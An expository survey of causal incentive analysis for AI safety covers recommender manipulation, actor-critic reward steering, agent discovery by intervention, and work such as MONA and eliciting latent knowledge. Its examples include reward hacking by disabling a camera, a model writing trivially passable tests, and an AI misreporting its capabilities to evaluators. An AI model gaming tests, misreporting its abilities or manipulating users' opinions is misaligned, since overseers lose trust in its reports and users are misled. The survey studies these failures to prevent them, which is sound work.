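One test is whether a variable X has a response incentive, meaning that every optimal decision rule responds to X. A decision rule responds to X if, in some circumstances, setting X to a different value would change the decision. Designers may want a response incentive when X is a shutdown button, but not when X is a person's race.

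In one example, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades. The model observes each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is its accuracy. Race influences which high school a student attends, high school influences the quality of education, and education influences grades. Gender influences none of these.

1. Delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that carries no information about utility once the decision and the other observations are known. Here this removes the arrow from gender.
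2. Look for a directed path from X to the decision. The diagram allows a response incentive on X exactly when such a path remains.

The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race but not on gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that a protected attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal decision rule is counterfactually unfair. They suggest removing the path by withholding the high school from the model.

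An arrow from gender to grades would reverse the conclusion about gender. Such an arrow might exist if, for example, some lecturers marked women more harshly. Gender would then help to predict grades, so the first step would keep the arrow from gender to the prediction, even if the high school were withheld.

### Instrumental control incentives

The other test concerns what an agent can achieve by influencing a variable. Take the system that recommends posts D, which affect the user's opinion O and clicks C. Suppose it makes its best choice of posts. Now imagine that the user sees those same posts but holds the opinion that some other posts d would have produced, and write C(O_d) for the resulting clicks. There is an instrumental control incentive on O if, for every optimal decision rule,

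E[C(O_d)] ≠ E[C]

for some d, where both averages condition on what the system observed before choosing.

As an invented example, let D be 1 for political posts and 0 for neutral ones, let opinion be O = D, and let clicks be C = 3 + D + 2O. Political posts are the best choice and get 6 clicks. If opinion instead had the value that neutral posts would have produced, O = 0, political posts would get 4 clicks, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

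The definition requires only that the two averages differ. If C = 3 + 4D − O, political posts are still the best choice and still get 6 clicks, but they would get 7 if they did not change the user's opinion. The incentive exists under this definition even though changing the opinion reduces the system's clicks by one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which defines intention for AI agents, describes these incentives in terms of whether an agent would benefit or suffer from control over a variable. Intention, by contrast, concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its decision rule.

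The test described earlier requires a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility. The user's original opinion fails this test because, although it affects clicks, the posts come too late to change it. A side effect of the posts also fails if it has no influence on clicks, however harmful it is.

### What it means for a diagram to admit an incentive

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one structural causal model with that diagram has it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier preprint, called the diagram "compatible with" the incentive, which may be clearer. No equations can produce the incentive without the path, and only some produce it when the path is there. For example, suppose C = 3 + D + OE, where E is a random variable that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. Opinion changes how often each user clicks,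 but the changes cancel out on average, so the system has no incentive to influence opinion.

The tests therefore cover every possible set of equations, but only one set of arrows. Adding an arrow can create a path but never remove one, so for instrumental control incentives, a missing arrow can hide an incentive, while an extra arrow can at worst cause a false alarm. An analyst who is unsure whether an arrow exists can include it, which is a worst-case approach like that of Multi-World Fairness. If only the direction is in doubt, the analyst can test both versions. This caution may flag many unimportant variables, because the tests do not measure how strong an incentive is.

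### A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks

To prevent manipulation, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, which changes the diagram. The new diagram contains the user's initial opinion O₁, a model M of that opinion, the posts D, the user's later opinion O₂ and the predicted clicks P. The recommender observes M before choosing the posts. D and O₁ influence O₂, while D and M determine P. No path leads from O₂ to P, so by this test there is no instrumental control incentive on the later opinion, and Everitt and colleagues concluded that the design avoids the problem.

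Kenton and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on how the designers obtained the rule for predicting clicks. Suppose the designers fitted the rule to records of past users, many of whom had seen outrage posts for weeks and become more receptive to them. The table gives invented numbers of clicks per ten posts.

| User | Outrage posts | Ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| New user | 2 | 4 |
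| User who has seen outrage posts for weeks | 7 | 4 |

If most of the records come from the second kind of user, the rule predicts about seven clicks for outrage posts, and the system recommends them even to new users. If outrage posts did not change opinions, the records would show two clicks, and the system would recommend ordinary posts. The corrected verdict is that the decision rule responds to how posts change people's opinions. In a mechanised causal graph, arrows run from the mechanism of O₂ to the mechanism of P, and from the mechanism of P to the decision rule.

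The path test correctly finds no instrumental control incentive, because changing the user's opinion does not change the predicted clicks within a single session. The mistake was to infer that the system would not exploit people's susceptibility. Kenton and colleagues interpret the system's behaviour as goal-directed influence, because it would choose different posts if people reacted differently. That interpretation is debatable, since the system gains nothing when a particular user changes their mind. But the system would still show users the posts that change their opinions, which is what the designers wanted to prevent.

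Everitt and colleagues saw this risk and wrote that the predictions must describe the original user. They suggested training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. In the example, a model of new users' clicks would predict two clicks for outrage posts. But the same diagram describes both versions of the system, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the design is safe.

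### An actor and a critic

Kenton and colleagues attribute a second case to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who raised it in a private communication in 2019. In an actor-critic system, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring. The diagram has six variables:

- A, the actor's action
- S, the state that results from the action
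- R, the reward
- Q, the critic's list of estimates, one for each possible action
- Y, the critic's estimate for the action taken
- W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the critic's estimate is accurate

The action affects the state, and the state determines the reward (A→S→R). The action and the critic's list together determine Y, and W depends on R and Y.

The actor only follows the critic's advice, so it may seem reasonable to label A a chance variable. Q is then the only decision, and W is the only utility. The only path from Q to W is Q→Y→W, which contains neither S nor R. Under this labeling, the system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward.

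This is wrong in any practical sense, because the system as a whole steers towards the reward. Suppose moving right brings a reward of 1 and moving left brings nothing. The critic learns to give moving right a higher estimate, and the actor learns to move right. If engineers swap the rewards and continue training, the critic's estimates change and the actor starts moving left.

The error comes from labelling the action, A, as a chance variable. This assumes that its mechanism is fixed, but the actor's rule responds to the critic's rule during training. In the corrected diagram, A is a decision whose utility is Y, and the critic is a separate agent with decision Q and utility W.

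Changing the label is not enough to detect the incentive. The test was designed for a single decision, and applying it to each agent separately would again find nothing, because the actor's only path to its utility is A→Y and the critic's is Q→Y→W. The actor and critic influence the state and reward only in combination, and Kenton and colleagues say that capturing this joint influence would require a new incentive concept. They also offer a simpler diagram that treats the whole system as one agent choosing A to raise R. Because of the path A→S→R, this agent has an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward.

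### When the tests can be trusted

In both cases, the diagram treated a mechanism as fixed when it actually responded to another mechanism. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the path tests only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to another mechanism. The recommender violated this condition because its rule for predicting clicks depended on how people's opinions changed. The first actor-critic diagram violated it because the actor's rule, which was not labelled as a decision rule, depended on the critic's.

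An engineer can check the condition by asking, for each chance or utility variable, whether its rule would have been different if another part of the system had worked differently. A handwritten reward that is never revised meets the condition. A reward model fitted to human ratings does not meet it if the diagram includes the raters, because different rating habits would have produced a different reward model.

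Kenton and colleagues consider the condition reasonable in many settings, since researchers often assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, the effect of altitude on temperature does not depend on the altitudes where a country's people live. The assumption is less plausible for AI systems in which engineers train one component on data about another. Kenton and colleagues say that the recommender case casts doubt on other applications of the tests, including work on reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward.

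An analyst who derives a mechanised graph from the original diagram will not find the problem that way. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adds arrows between mechanisms only where they lead into decision rules. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) includes such an arrow when the best decision rule depends on the other mechanism. Neither procedure can add the missing arrow that caused the recommender error, because it leads into the rule for predicting clicks, which the diagram does not treat as a decision rule. Kenton and colleagues found the arrow with a discovery algorithm that starts from interventions on the system.

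They leave a version of the tests for dependent mechanisms to future work. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also says its results may make incentive analysis with these graphs possible.

### Keeping several diagrams at once

Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe a causal Bayesian game, a model they adapt from work by Gonzalez Soto and colleagues in 2019. The model contains several possible game graphs, and each player assigns a probability to each graph and has beliefs about the other players' probabilities. In their example, an attacker decides whether to attack and a defender decides whether to carry out a threat of retaliation. The two graphs differ in whether the defender's capacity to retaliate can influence the attacker's decision, and the defender gives each graph a probability of one half.

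The recommender's choice can depend on how likely it thinks each graph is. Suppose its reward is actual clicks, and it assigns probability p to a graph in which outrage posts change opinions and get seven clicks, and 1 − p to one in which they don't and get two. It expects 7p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 5p clicks from outrage posts and 4 from ordinary ones, so it recommends outrage posts if p is above 0.4. Vonk and colleagues' formula for an equilibrium multiplies the utility in each graph by a belief but does not add the results across graphs. Multiplying by a belief cannot change the best choice within a graph, so they presumably intended a sum.

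An analyst needs the players' probabilities to predict what they will do, but these probabilities do not express the analyst's own doubt about which diagram is right. The analyst could express that doubt with a separate prior, but it would cover only the graphs on the list. If every listed graph leaves out how the designers fitted the click predictor, the analysis will miss the recommender error. The definition also excludes games in which one player's decision directly affects another's. Vonk and colleagues acknowledge that the extra complexity of calculating equilibria may impede practical use.

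*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which are game graphs, to allow players to have inconsistent beliefs about which game they are playing. In its example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The system has a 10% chance of being highly capable, and the human can observe its capabilities directly. The system wrongly believes that the human is screening for dangerous capabilities and can learn about them only from its report. It receives a payoff of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise.

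According to the system's own diagram, its best plan is always to report low capabilities, which it expects to earn 1 every time. But the human deploys only systems that report honestly, so the plan fails whenever capabilities are high and earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, while honest reports would have earned 1. An analyst who used only the true diagram would wrongly predict honesty, because the system chooses its plan using a diagram that lacks one of the true diagram's arrows.

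### Diagrams in recent safety research

Recent safety papers still take their diagrams as given. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) says that Everitt and colleagues' approach identifies an agent's incentives "given a causal graph". *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists designing recommenders that would not polarise their users' politics as one use of causal influence diagrams. As the case above shows, whether such a design works can depend on details that are not in the diagram.

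Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the path test in *MONA* to support a training method developed at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the later consequences of each action. This can teach it reward hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a camera and then taking advantage of not being seen. MONA rewards each action immediately and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward in the diagram for ordinary training, but only on the current state and the current step's rewards in the diagram for MONA.

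This result holds only if no arrow runs from the action's later outcomes to the overseer's approval. The designers can choose to leave out that arrow, but not the arrow from people's opinions to their clicks. Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes and found that multi-step reward hacking can return.

In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had not seen. This supports the diagram's prediction about reward hacking, but MONA does not meet Kenton and colleagues' condition. An overseer who understands the consequences of actions would approve of different actions if the world worked differently, so the approval rule responds to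 the mechanisms behind later states. The agent can therefore learn to steer those states in ways the overseer favours, as the designers intend, even though it has no incentive to control them according to the path test.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, also start from an assumed diagram. They study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. In one example, the system sees three weather measurements, all influenced by sunshine, and answers questions about the weather. The developers cannot observe the sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the system's utility.

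Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the true environment and another for the system's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it is correct according to the first diagram, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the second. They prove that training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting its own beliefs, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. This can happen if the evaluator would make mistakes in other conditions and the training method does not favour any system over an equally capable one.

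The proof covers every environment that meets its conditions, so a wrong arrow in the weather example would not undermine it. But whether it applies to a particular AI system depends on assumptions about the diagrams. Friedl and colleagues assume that both diagrams contain the same variables, that the system is not mistaken about what it observes, and that the evaluator has a correct model of the world. They call the last assumption "overly optimistic" and suggest that the framework of Foxabbott and colleagues could represent an evaluator whose model is wrong.

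## Identifying agents through experiments

The incentive analyses described so far all start from a diagram a researcher has drawn. Kenton and colleagues proposed a way to get the diagram from experiments. The experimenter changes how one part of a system works, gives the rest a chance to adapt, and records what changes. The pattern of responses shows which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and how many agents there are.

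### Agents as systems that adapt

The procedure relies on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its set of decision rules) if its actions affected the world differently.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets the definition. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew this, it would probably charge a different price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet the definition. It reduces the flow of water as well as a purpose-built plug would, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues call such a rock accidentally optimal. To tell the rock from the firm, an observer has to know what each would do in other circumstances, because both can produce good results in the actual ones.

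A firm that never heard about its customers' new habits would keep its old price, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the firm was not an agent. The experiments therefore have to give a system a chance to learn what has changed.

### The mouse and the cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. It reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips on the icy floor to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Let D be the mouse's choice, X its final position, and U its utility, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The causal graph is D→X→U.

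If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. The difference between the two is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Heading right is therefore better when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and heading left is better when only one of them is above one half.

| p (no slip) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if heading right | Chance if heading left | Best move |
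|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.46 | Right |

Moving the cheese to the other side flips the best move. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't aim for also flips it, because the mouse should then aim away from the cheese. Making both changes restores the original best move. In the last row, the ice is more slippery than before but the best move is the same, so an experimenter who tried only that change would not discover that the mouse takes the ice into account.

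The mechanised causal graph adds three nodes: M_D for the mouse's decision rule, M_X for the rule that governs slipping (the value of p), and M_U for the rule that governs the cheese (the value of q). Each has an arrow to its own variable. Two more arrows, M_X→M_D and M_U→M_D, show that the decision rule responds to the ice and the cheese. No arrow leads into M_X or M_U, because neither the ice nor the cheese adapts to anything. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, which introduced graphs of this kind for games, the decisions and utilities are already labelled. Kenton and colleagues removed the labels so that they could infer them from experiments.

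Changing a mechanism differs from setting a variable. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only between rounds. To change M_U, the experimenter puts the cheese on the left in most rounds, and the mouse can learn to go left. To set X, the experimenter waits until the mouse has finished learning and then places it on one of the squares in a single round, so it has no chance to adapt. Measuring M_D also takes many rounds, because one move is not enough to identify the mouse's rule.

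An appendix to the paper shows where the arrows between mechanisms come from, using a program that repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. If we draw two rounds separately, arrows run from the choice and reward in round 1 to the rule that the program follows in round 2. If we leave out the round 1 choice and reward, an arrow runs directly from the reward's mechanism to the later rule. Merging the two rounds gives the mechanised graph, in which an arrow from M_U to M_D summarises learning from experience.

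### Finding the arrows

Kenton and colleagues find the arrows with a procedure called leave-one-out causal discovery, which treats mechanisms as variables like any others.

1. Choose two variables, W and V.
2. Fix every other variable by intervention.
3. Set W to one value and then to another, and compare the distribution of V.
4. If the distribution differs for any two values of W, under any setting of the other variables, draw an arrow from W to V.
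5. Repeat for every ordered pair.

To test for M_U→M_D, the experimenter keeps p at 0.75 and lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1. The mouse switches from right to left, so the arrow exists. Keeping q at 0.9 and lowering p to 0.25 shows that M_X→M_D also exists. Training the mouse to go left does not affect the ice, so there is no arrow from M_D to M_X.

Leave-one-out discovery is much simpler than PC or GES because the experimenter controls everything except the variable under study. Unmeasured confounders cannot bias the comparison, and the experiments can distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. The method also works when the graph has loops. In a hiring example from *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, a worker decides whether to attend university, and a firm that sees only the worker's education decides whether to make an offer. The worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule and vice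 versa, so arrows run both ways between the two rules. PC does not allow such loops, but leave-one-out discovery can handle them because it fixes one rule while testing the other.

Kenton and colleagues state that the procedure always returns the correct graph, and say this follows immediately from the definitions. The earlier coin example, Y = A xor U, is an exception. Setting A never changes the distribution of Y, so the procedure misses the arrow from A to Y. In a mechanised graph, the procedure does find the arrow if the experimenter can also replace the rule for Y with a deterministic one, such as "copy A".

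### Separating goals from means

The mouse's rule responds to the ice as well as the cheese, but the mouse wants only the cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two by looking for terminal edges, which are arrows from one mechanism (M_W) to another (M_V) that pass two further tests, here called the goal test and the decision test.

- **Goal test:** make everything that W directly influences stop depending on W. If M_V can still respond to M_W, then W matters for its own sake.
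- **Decision test:** make everything that V directly influences stop depending on V. If M_V then stops responding to M_W, V had been adapting because of its consequences.

The system has to know about these changes too, so the experimenter makes them to the mechanisms.

To test the arrow M_X→M_D, the experimenter arranges for the mouse to get cheese half the time wherever it lands. The mouse then has no reason to care about slipping, so it ignores changes in p, and the arrow fails the goal test. The arrow M_U→M_D passes because U influences no other variable, so there is nothing to cut. For the decision test, the experimenter makes the mouse land on a random side whatever it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to change its rule when the cheese moves, so M_U→M_D passes this test too and is a terminal edge.

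The decision test excludes rules that change for other reasons. In the recommender case, the rule for predicting clicks would respond to how people's opinions change even if nothing depended on the predictions, so the procedure does not label the predictions as a decision.

The terminal edges then determine the labels. If a terminal edge runs from M_W to M_V, V is a decision and W is a utility. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. This gives one agent for the mouse, with decision D and utility U, and two for the actor-critic system. It gives none for a chain X→Y→Z whose mechanisms never respond to one another, so the result is an ordinary causal graph.

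Kenton and colleagues also reconsider a case in which a human can override an AI system's actions. Their graph distinguishes the action the system chooses from the action that takes effect. The mechanism for the action that takes effect describes when the human overrides the system. The system's decision rule responds to this mechanism, because a plan that ignores which actions the human will override is usually worse. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt had drawn the decision rule itself as a decision with an arrow from the override, which could suggest that the system sees each override before it acts. In the mechanised graph, the system adapts to the general pattern of overrides without observing any particular one in advance.

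Another algorithm derives a mechanised graph from a game graph. Under the assumptions below, converting a game graph to a mechanised graph and back returns the original. The round trip can lose information if it starts from a mechanised graph, such as the arrow into the click-prediction rule in the recommender case.

### When the labels are guaranteed to be right

Theorem 1 says that if a system really is a game that meets five assumptions, the procedure recovers its game graph exactly, including the arrows, the labels and which agent owns each decision and utility. In plain words, the assumptions are:

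1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Directed paths from its decisions to its utilities connect all of them into a single group, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, every agent makes the best response to the new circumstances and to the other agents' rules, in every situation it could face.
3. When several rules are equally good, an agent always picks between them in the same order of preference.
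4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal edges leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes.

To see how the proof uses the assumptions, suppose a decision D has a path to a utility U, and each can be 0 or 1. By assumption 5, the experimenter can make every variable on the path copy the one before, so that U = 1 exactly when D = 1. By assumption 2, the agent chooses D = 1. When the experimenter reverses the rule for U, the agent switches to D = 0, so M_D responds to M_U. If the experimenter then cuts D off from everything it influences, all decision rules are equally good. By assumption 3, the agent keeps to its preferred one, so M_D stops responding to M_U and the arrow from M_U to M_D is terminal.

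Even the mouse example depends heavily on Assumption 3. Suppose the experimenter uses only deterministic rules. There are four for the mouse's position (where it aimed, the opposite side, always left, always right) and four for the cheese (on the right, on the left, everywhere, nowhere). The mouse's choice matters in only four of the 16 combinations. In the other 12, left and right are equally good. If the mouse's habits in those 12 cases happened to vary with the rule for the cheese, M_U→M_D could fail the decision test, and the procedure would classify the mouse as a non-agent. An experimenter who trained a program only once in each setting could get this result by chance.

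Kenton and colleagues describe all the assumptions except the first as more benign. For real AI systems, Assumption 2 seems at least as hard to meet as the first. Training often stops well short of the best possible rule, and a program that had not learned to cope with a new floor would look as though the floor were irrelevant to its decisions.

The procedure will still detect a decision under weaker conditions, although it may then mislabel other variables as decisions. The model must include the utility or a variable on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the best policy, and the policy must be able to respond to those changes.

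### What a real experiment would involve

All the paper's examples are thought experiments. Kenton and colleagues specify a game, work out the best decision rules mathematically, and deduce what the algorithms would find, without training a program or collecting data. In the mouse example, they already knew that D was a decision when they calculated how M_D would respond.

The number of interventions would be a practical obstacle even in this small example. With the deterministic rules above, D, X, U and M_D have two possible values each, and M_X and M_U have four each. To find every arrow into D, the experimenter has to try every combination of values for the other five variables, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 settings.

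| Variable under study | Settings of the other five |
|---|---|
| D | 128 |
| X | 128 |
| U | 128 |
| M_D | 128 |
| M_X | 64 |
| M_U | 64 |
| Total | 640 |

Each setting requires enough rounds to estimate a distribution, and the mouse may first have to relearn. Finding an arrow can be quick, since three settings of the ice and the cheese are enough to reveal both arrows into M_D. Most of the work is showing that other arrows do not exist, because any untested setting might have produced a response.

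Background knowledge reduces the total. If the experimenter already knows the graph D→X→U and knows that no single round affects any mechanism, they only need to find the arrows between mechanisms. This takes 16 settings for M_D and eight each for M_X and M_U, or 32 in all. The tests for terminal edges reuse these settings.

Larger systems are much harder. With ten recorded variables and ten mechanisms, each with only two values, the full procedure has 20 × 2¹⁹ settings, or more than ten million. The number is this large because the algorithm, as written, checks each pair of variables under every setting of all the others. When asked about running time in the comments on a forum post he wrote with colleagues, Kenton guessed that it grows with the square of the number of variables, but noted that he had not considered it in detail. His guess would be right if each pair needed a fixed number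 of comparisons. Kenton also suggested merging variables to reduce their number. He expected that this would not change whether the procedure finds any agent, though it might change the number of agents and the labels, and said he had no results on it.

The paper notes that other discovery algorithms could be more efficient but would usually require stronger assumptions. It leaves to future work when agents could be identified from observations alone, without interventions. For now, the method needs access that is rare outside software. A researcher can retrain a simulated mouse on a different floor, but cannot easily change how a whole population reacts to news and then wait for a commercial recommender to adapt.

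### Cases the procedure gets wrong

Kenton and colleagues give two examples that violate assumption 1. In one, a robot assists a human who knows what they want. Each makes two decisions, and the robot makes its decisions after observing the human's behaviour. Both have the same utility, which is how well the result matches the human's preferences. Terminal edges run from the mechanism of this utility to all four decision rules, so the labelling step assigns all four decisions to a single agent.

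The arrows are right here, and only the assignment of decisions to agents is wrong. But this mistake could mislead an analyst about safety. The robot has to infer the human's preferences and may get them wrong, and an analyst who saw a single agent could miss this risk by assuming that all four decisions follow one plan. Kenton and colleagues suggest using loops to separate the human from the robot. If the human's rule and the robot's rule depend on each other, the decisions might belong to different agents. They have not developed this idea into an algorithm.

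In the other example, an agent's decision does not influence its own utility. Suppose a city decides each day whether to inspect a restaurant, at no cost to itself, and cares only about hygiene. The restaurant decides whether to clean before it knows if an inspector will come, and pays a fine if an inspector finds it dirty. This example is invented, but its graph has the structure that Kenton and colleagues describe. Today's inspection comes too late to affect today's cleaning, so no directed path leads from the city's decision to its utility. The city's inspection rule still matters, because a restaurant that expects frequent inspections will clean more.

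The procedure tests the city's rule while the restaurant's rule is fixed. Inspections then make no difference to hygiene, so the city has no reason to respond to anything, and the procedure labels both the inspection and hygiene as chance variables. It therefore misses an agent that influences others through its reputation or its commitments. Kenton and colleagues ask which agents learn to use this kind of influence, but do not answer the question.

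The definition counts the training process as an agent but generally not the system once it has stopped learning, so the result of an experiment depends on whether the experimenter intervenes before or after training. If a robot mouse finishes training with q = 0.9 and the experimenter then lowers q to 0.1, the robot keeps heading right and finds the cheese only 30% of the time. If the experimenter lowers q before training, the robot learns to head left.

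Kenton and colleagues accept this result and consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. A safety test that finds no agent in a finished system is therefore not very reassuring. Training could have shaped the robot to pursue cheese very effectively under the conditions it was built for, and the experiment on the finished robot would still find no agent.

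*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) adopts the same definition but studies agents that adapt without retraining. Their policy takes information about the change as an additional input. Even a language model with fixed weights might adapt in this way if the experimenter described the change in its prompt.

### Why data from agents break a common assumption

Many methods in causal machine learning, including some for causal discovery, rely on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, intervening on one variable's mechanism does not change any other mechanism, and knowing one mechanism provides no information about another.

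Kenton and colleagues argue that agents violate both parts of the principle. When the experimenter moves the cheese, the mouse's decision rule changes too, so the mechanisms are not separate. The decision rule also carries information about the cheese. Someone who knows that the mouse rarely slips and sees it repeatedly head right can conclude that the cheese is usually on the right. The principle therefore fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that affects that rule. Kenton and colleagues expect that this is likely in sociological data and in data generated by reinforcement learning agents during training. They hope their algorithm will help researchers find the arrows responsible and restrict the principle to systems where it holds.

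The argument follows from the definition of an agent, but its force depends on how detailed the model is. In the drawing with two separate rounds, the reward mechanism affected the later rule only through the reward the program received, and the way the program learned did not change. The dependence between mechanisms appeared when we removed the first round from the drawing. A model that includes the history of learning may therefore satisfy the principle even though the usual summary does not.

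Data on admissions, hiring and lending also come from people who adapt. If a university gives the entrance exam more weight and applicants prepare for it more in response, an analyst who replaced only the admission rule in a structural causal model, keeping every other equation, would predict the wrong exam scores. This problem arises when predicting the effects of a new, fairer rule. Counterfactual fairness is less affected because it concerns what would have happened to one applicant under the existing equations, and a hypothetical change to one person gives nobody else a reason to adapt.

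### Objections and replies

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm requires knowing in advance which variables are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, raised this in a comment under their post. He agreed that the definition works well on graphs that already separate mechanisms from other variables, but saw no formal procedure for dividing up a physical system. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight reflects a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have right answers, and concluded that the definition serves mainly to "crystallise how hard it is to identify agents".

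Everitt replied that a repeated game provides a natural division, as with the program that learns from rewards. A reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He was also interested in what he called proper agents, which adapt by themselves and would include humans but probably not ants.

This answers Carey for systems that face the same task many times and learn between attempts, but it is less helpful for a reflex, because nobody can rerun evolution with different rules. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) repeat the objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, although MacDermott and Everitt co-wrote both papers. They point out that the earlier method requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand and only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. It would classify a mouse that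 adapts to every change the same way as one that adapts only to extreme changes.

MacDermott and colleagues also see an advantage in experiments. Their measure uses behaviour under one set of conditions, where a false goal may predict behaviour as well as the true one. For example, if the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that wants cheese behaves exactly like a mouse that likes going right. Moving the cheese would distinguish the two mice, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals from false ones in general.

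In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Kenton and colleagues' post, Roman Leventov argued that their paper does not provide a valid method for finding agents in empirical data. He wrote that a mechanism is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination" if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through the variable it governs. Kenton and colleagues partly concede this in their modelling advice, which requires a clear way to measure and change every mechanism. That requirement excludes many of the social systems in which an analyst might want to look for agents.

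Leventov also objected to the assumption that policies stay fixed within a round. Humans and other reflective agents may change their policy because of a single event, and other agents may anticipate the change. The formalism can handle some of these cases, but only when the analyst thought to include the event among the agent's observations, so that "do this unless that happens" is a single decision rule.

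Everitt first replied that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant" to the value of the work, which lay in clarifying concepts. After a commenter objected that the paper repeatedly refers to experiments and empirical data, he said he had put this too strongly. He said it mattered that the experiments could be run in principle, but that an algorithm that lists every agent in an environment was "not possible, at least not yet". The paper became a journal article in 2023, according to *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*. The reprinted abstract is more cautious than the original, describing an algorithm for discovering the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

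### Later work on interventions

Two later papers help specify what an experimenter would have to do. Earlier work assumed that either all agents learn of an intervention before they choose their policies or none do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* allows some agents to know while others do not. In the hiring example, the worker might know about a new university subsidy while the firm does not. This should make leave-one-out tests easier to arrange, because an experimenter testing how the worker's rule responds needs to inform only the worker. The firm's rule is fixed anyway.

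*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* shows that "intervening on a policy" can mean two different things when several agents run the same program. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An experimenter could alter one copy after it is compiled from the source code. This would not affect the other copy, so the graph has no arrow between the two policies, and their similarity comes from a common cause. The experimenter could instead change what the source code compiles to in every case. Both policies would then change together, so the graph has an arrow between them. Developers often run many copies of one AI model, so an experimenter would have to choose between these interventions before looking for arrows.

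Other researchers have adopted the definition without the experiments. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses it to define functional agency, which concerns what a system does, not what it experiences. The paper presents it as better than definitions that rely on undefined terms such as "goal" and "perception", and adds that choosing actions in this way requires a model of how they lead to outcomes.

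## Inferring an agent's goals and causal beliefs from its behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' procedure needs an experimenter who can change how a system's surroundings work and then let the system relearn. Often an observer can only watch a system, or tell it about a change and see how it responds. Several papers work out how much such an observer can learn about a system's goals and the causal graph behind its decisions.

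### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining the same behaviour. A device explanation is a list of how the system reacts to each input. An agent explanation consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it.

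The observer gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Each probability on the right is an average over many specific explanations. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There are four agent explanations, one for each balloon, and each allows for occasional mistakes. A device explanation is a rule that determines the next move from the previous move and the kind of square in front of the triangle. There are 24 combinations of previous move and square, and four possible next moves for each, which gives about 10¹⁴ rules. The table converts the paper's results into odds.

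| Behaviour | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | 300 million to 1 |
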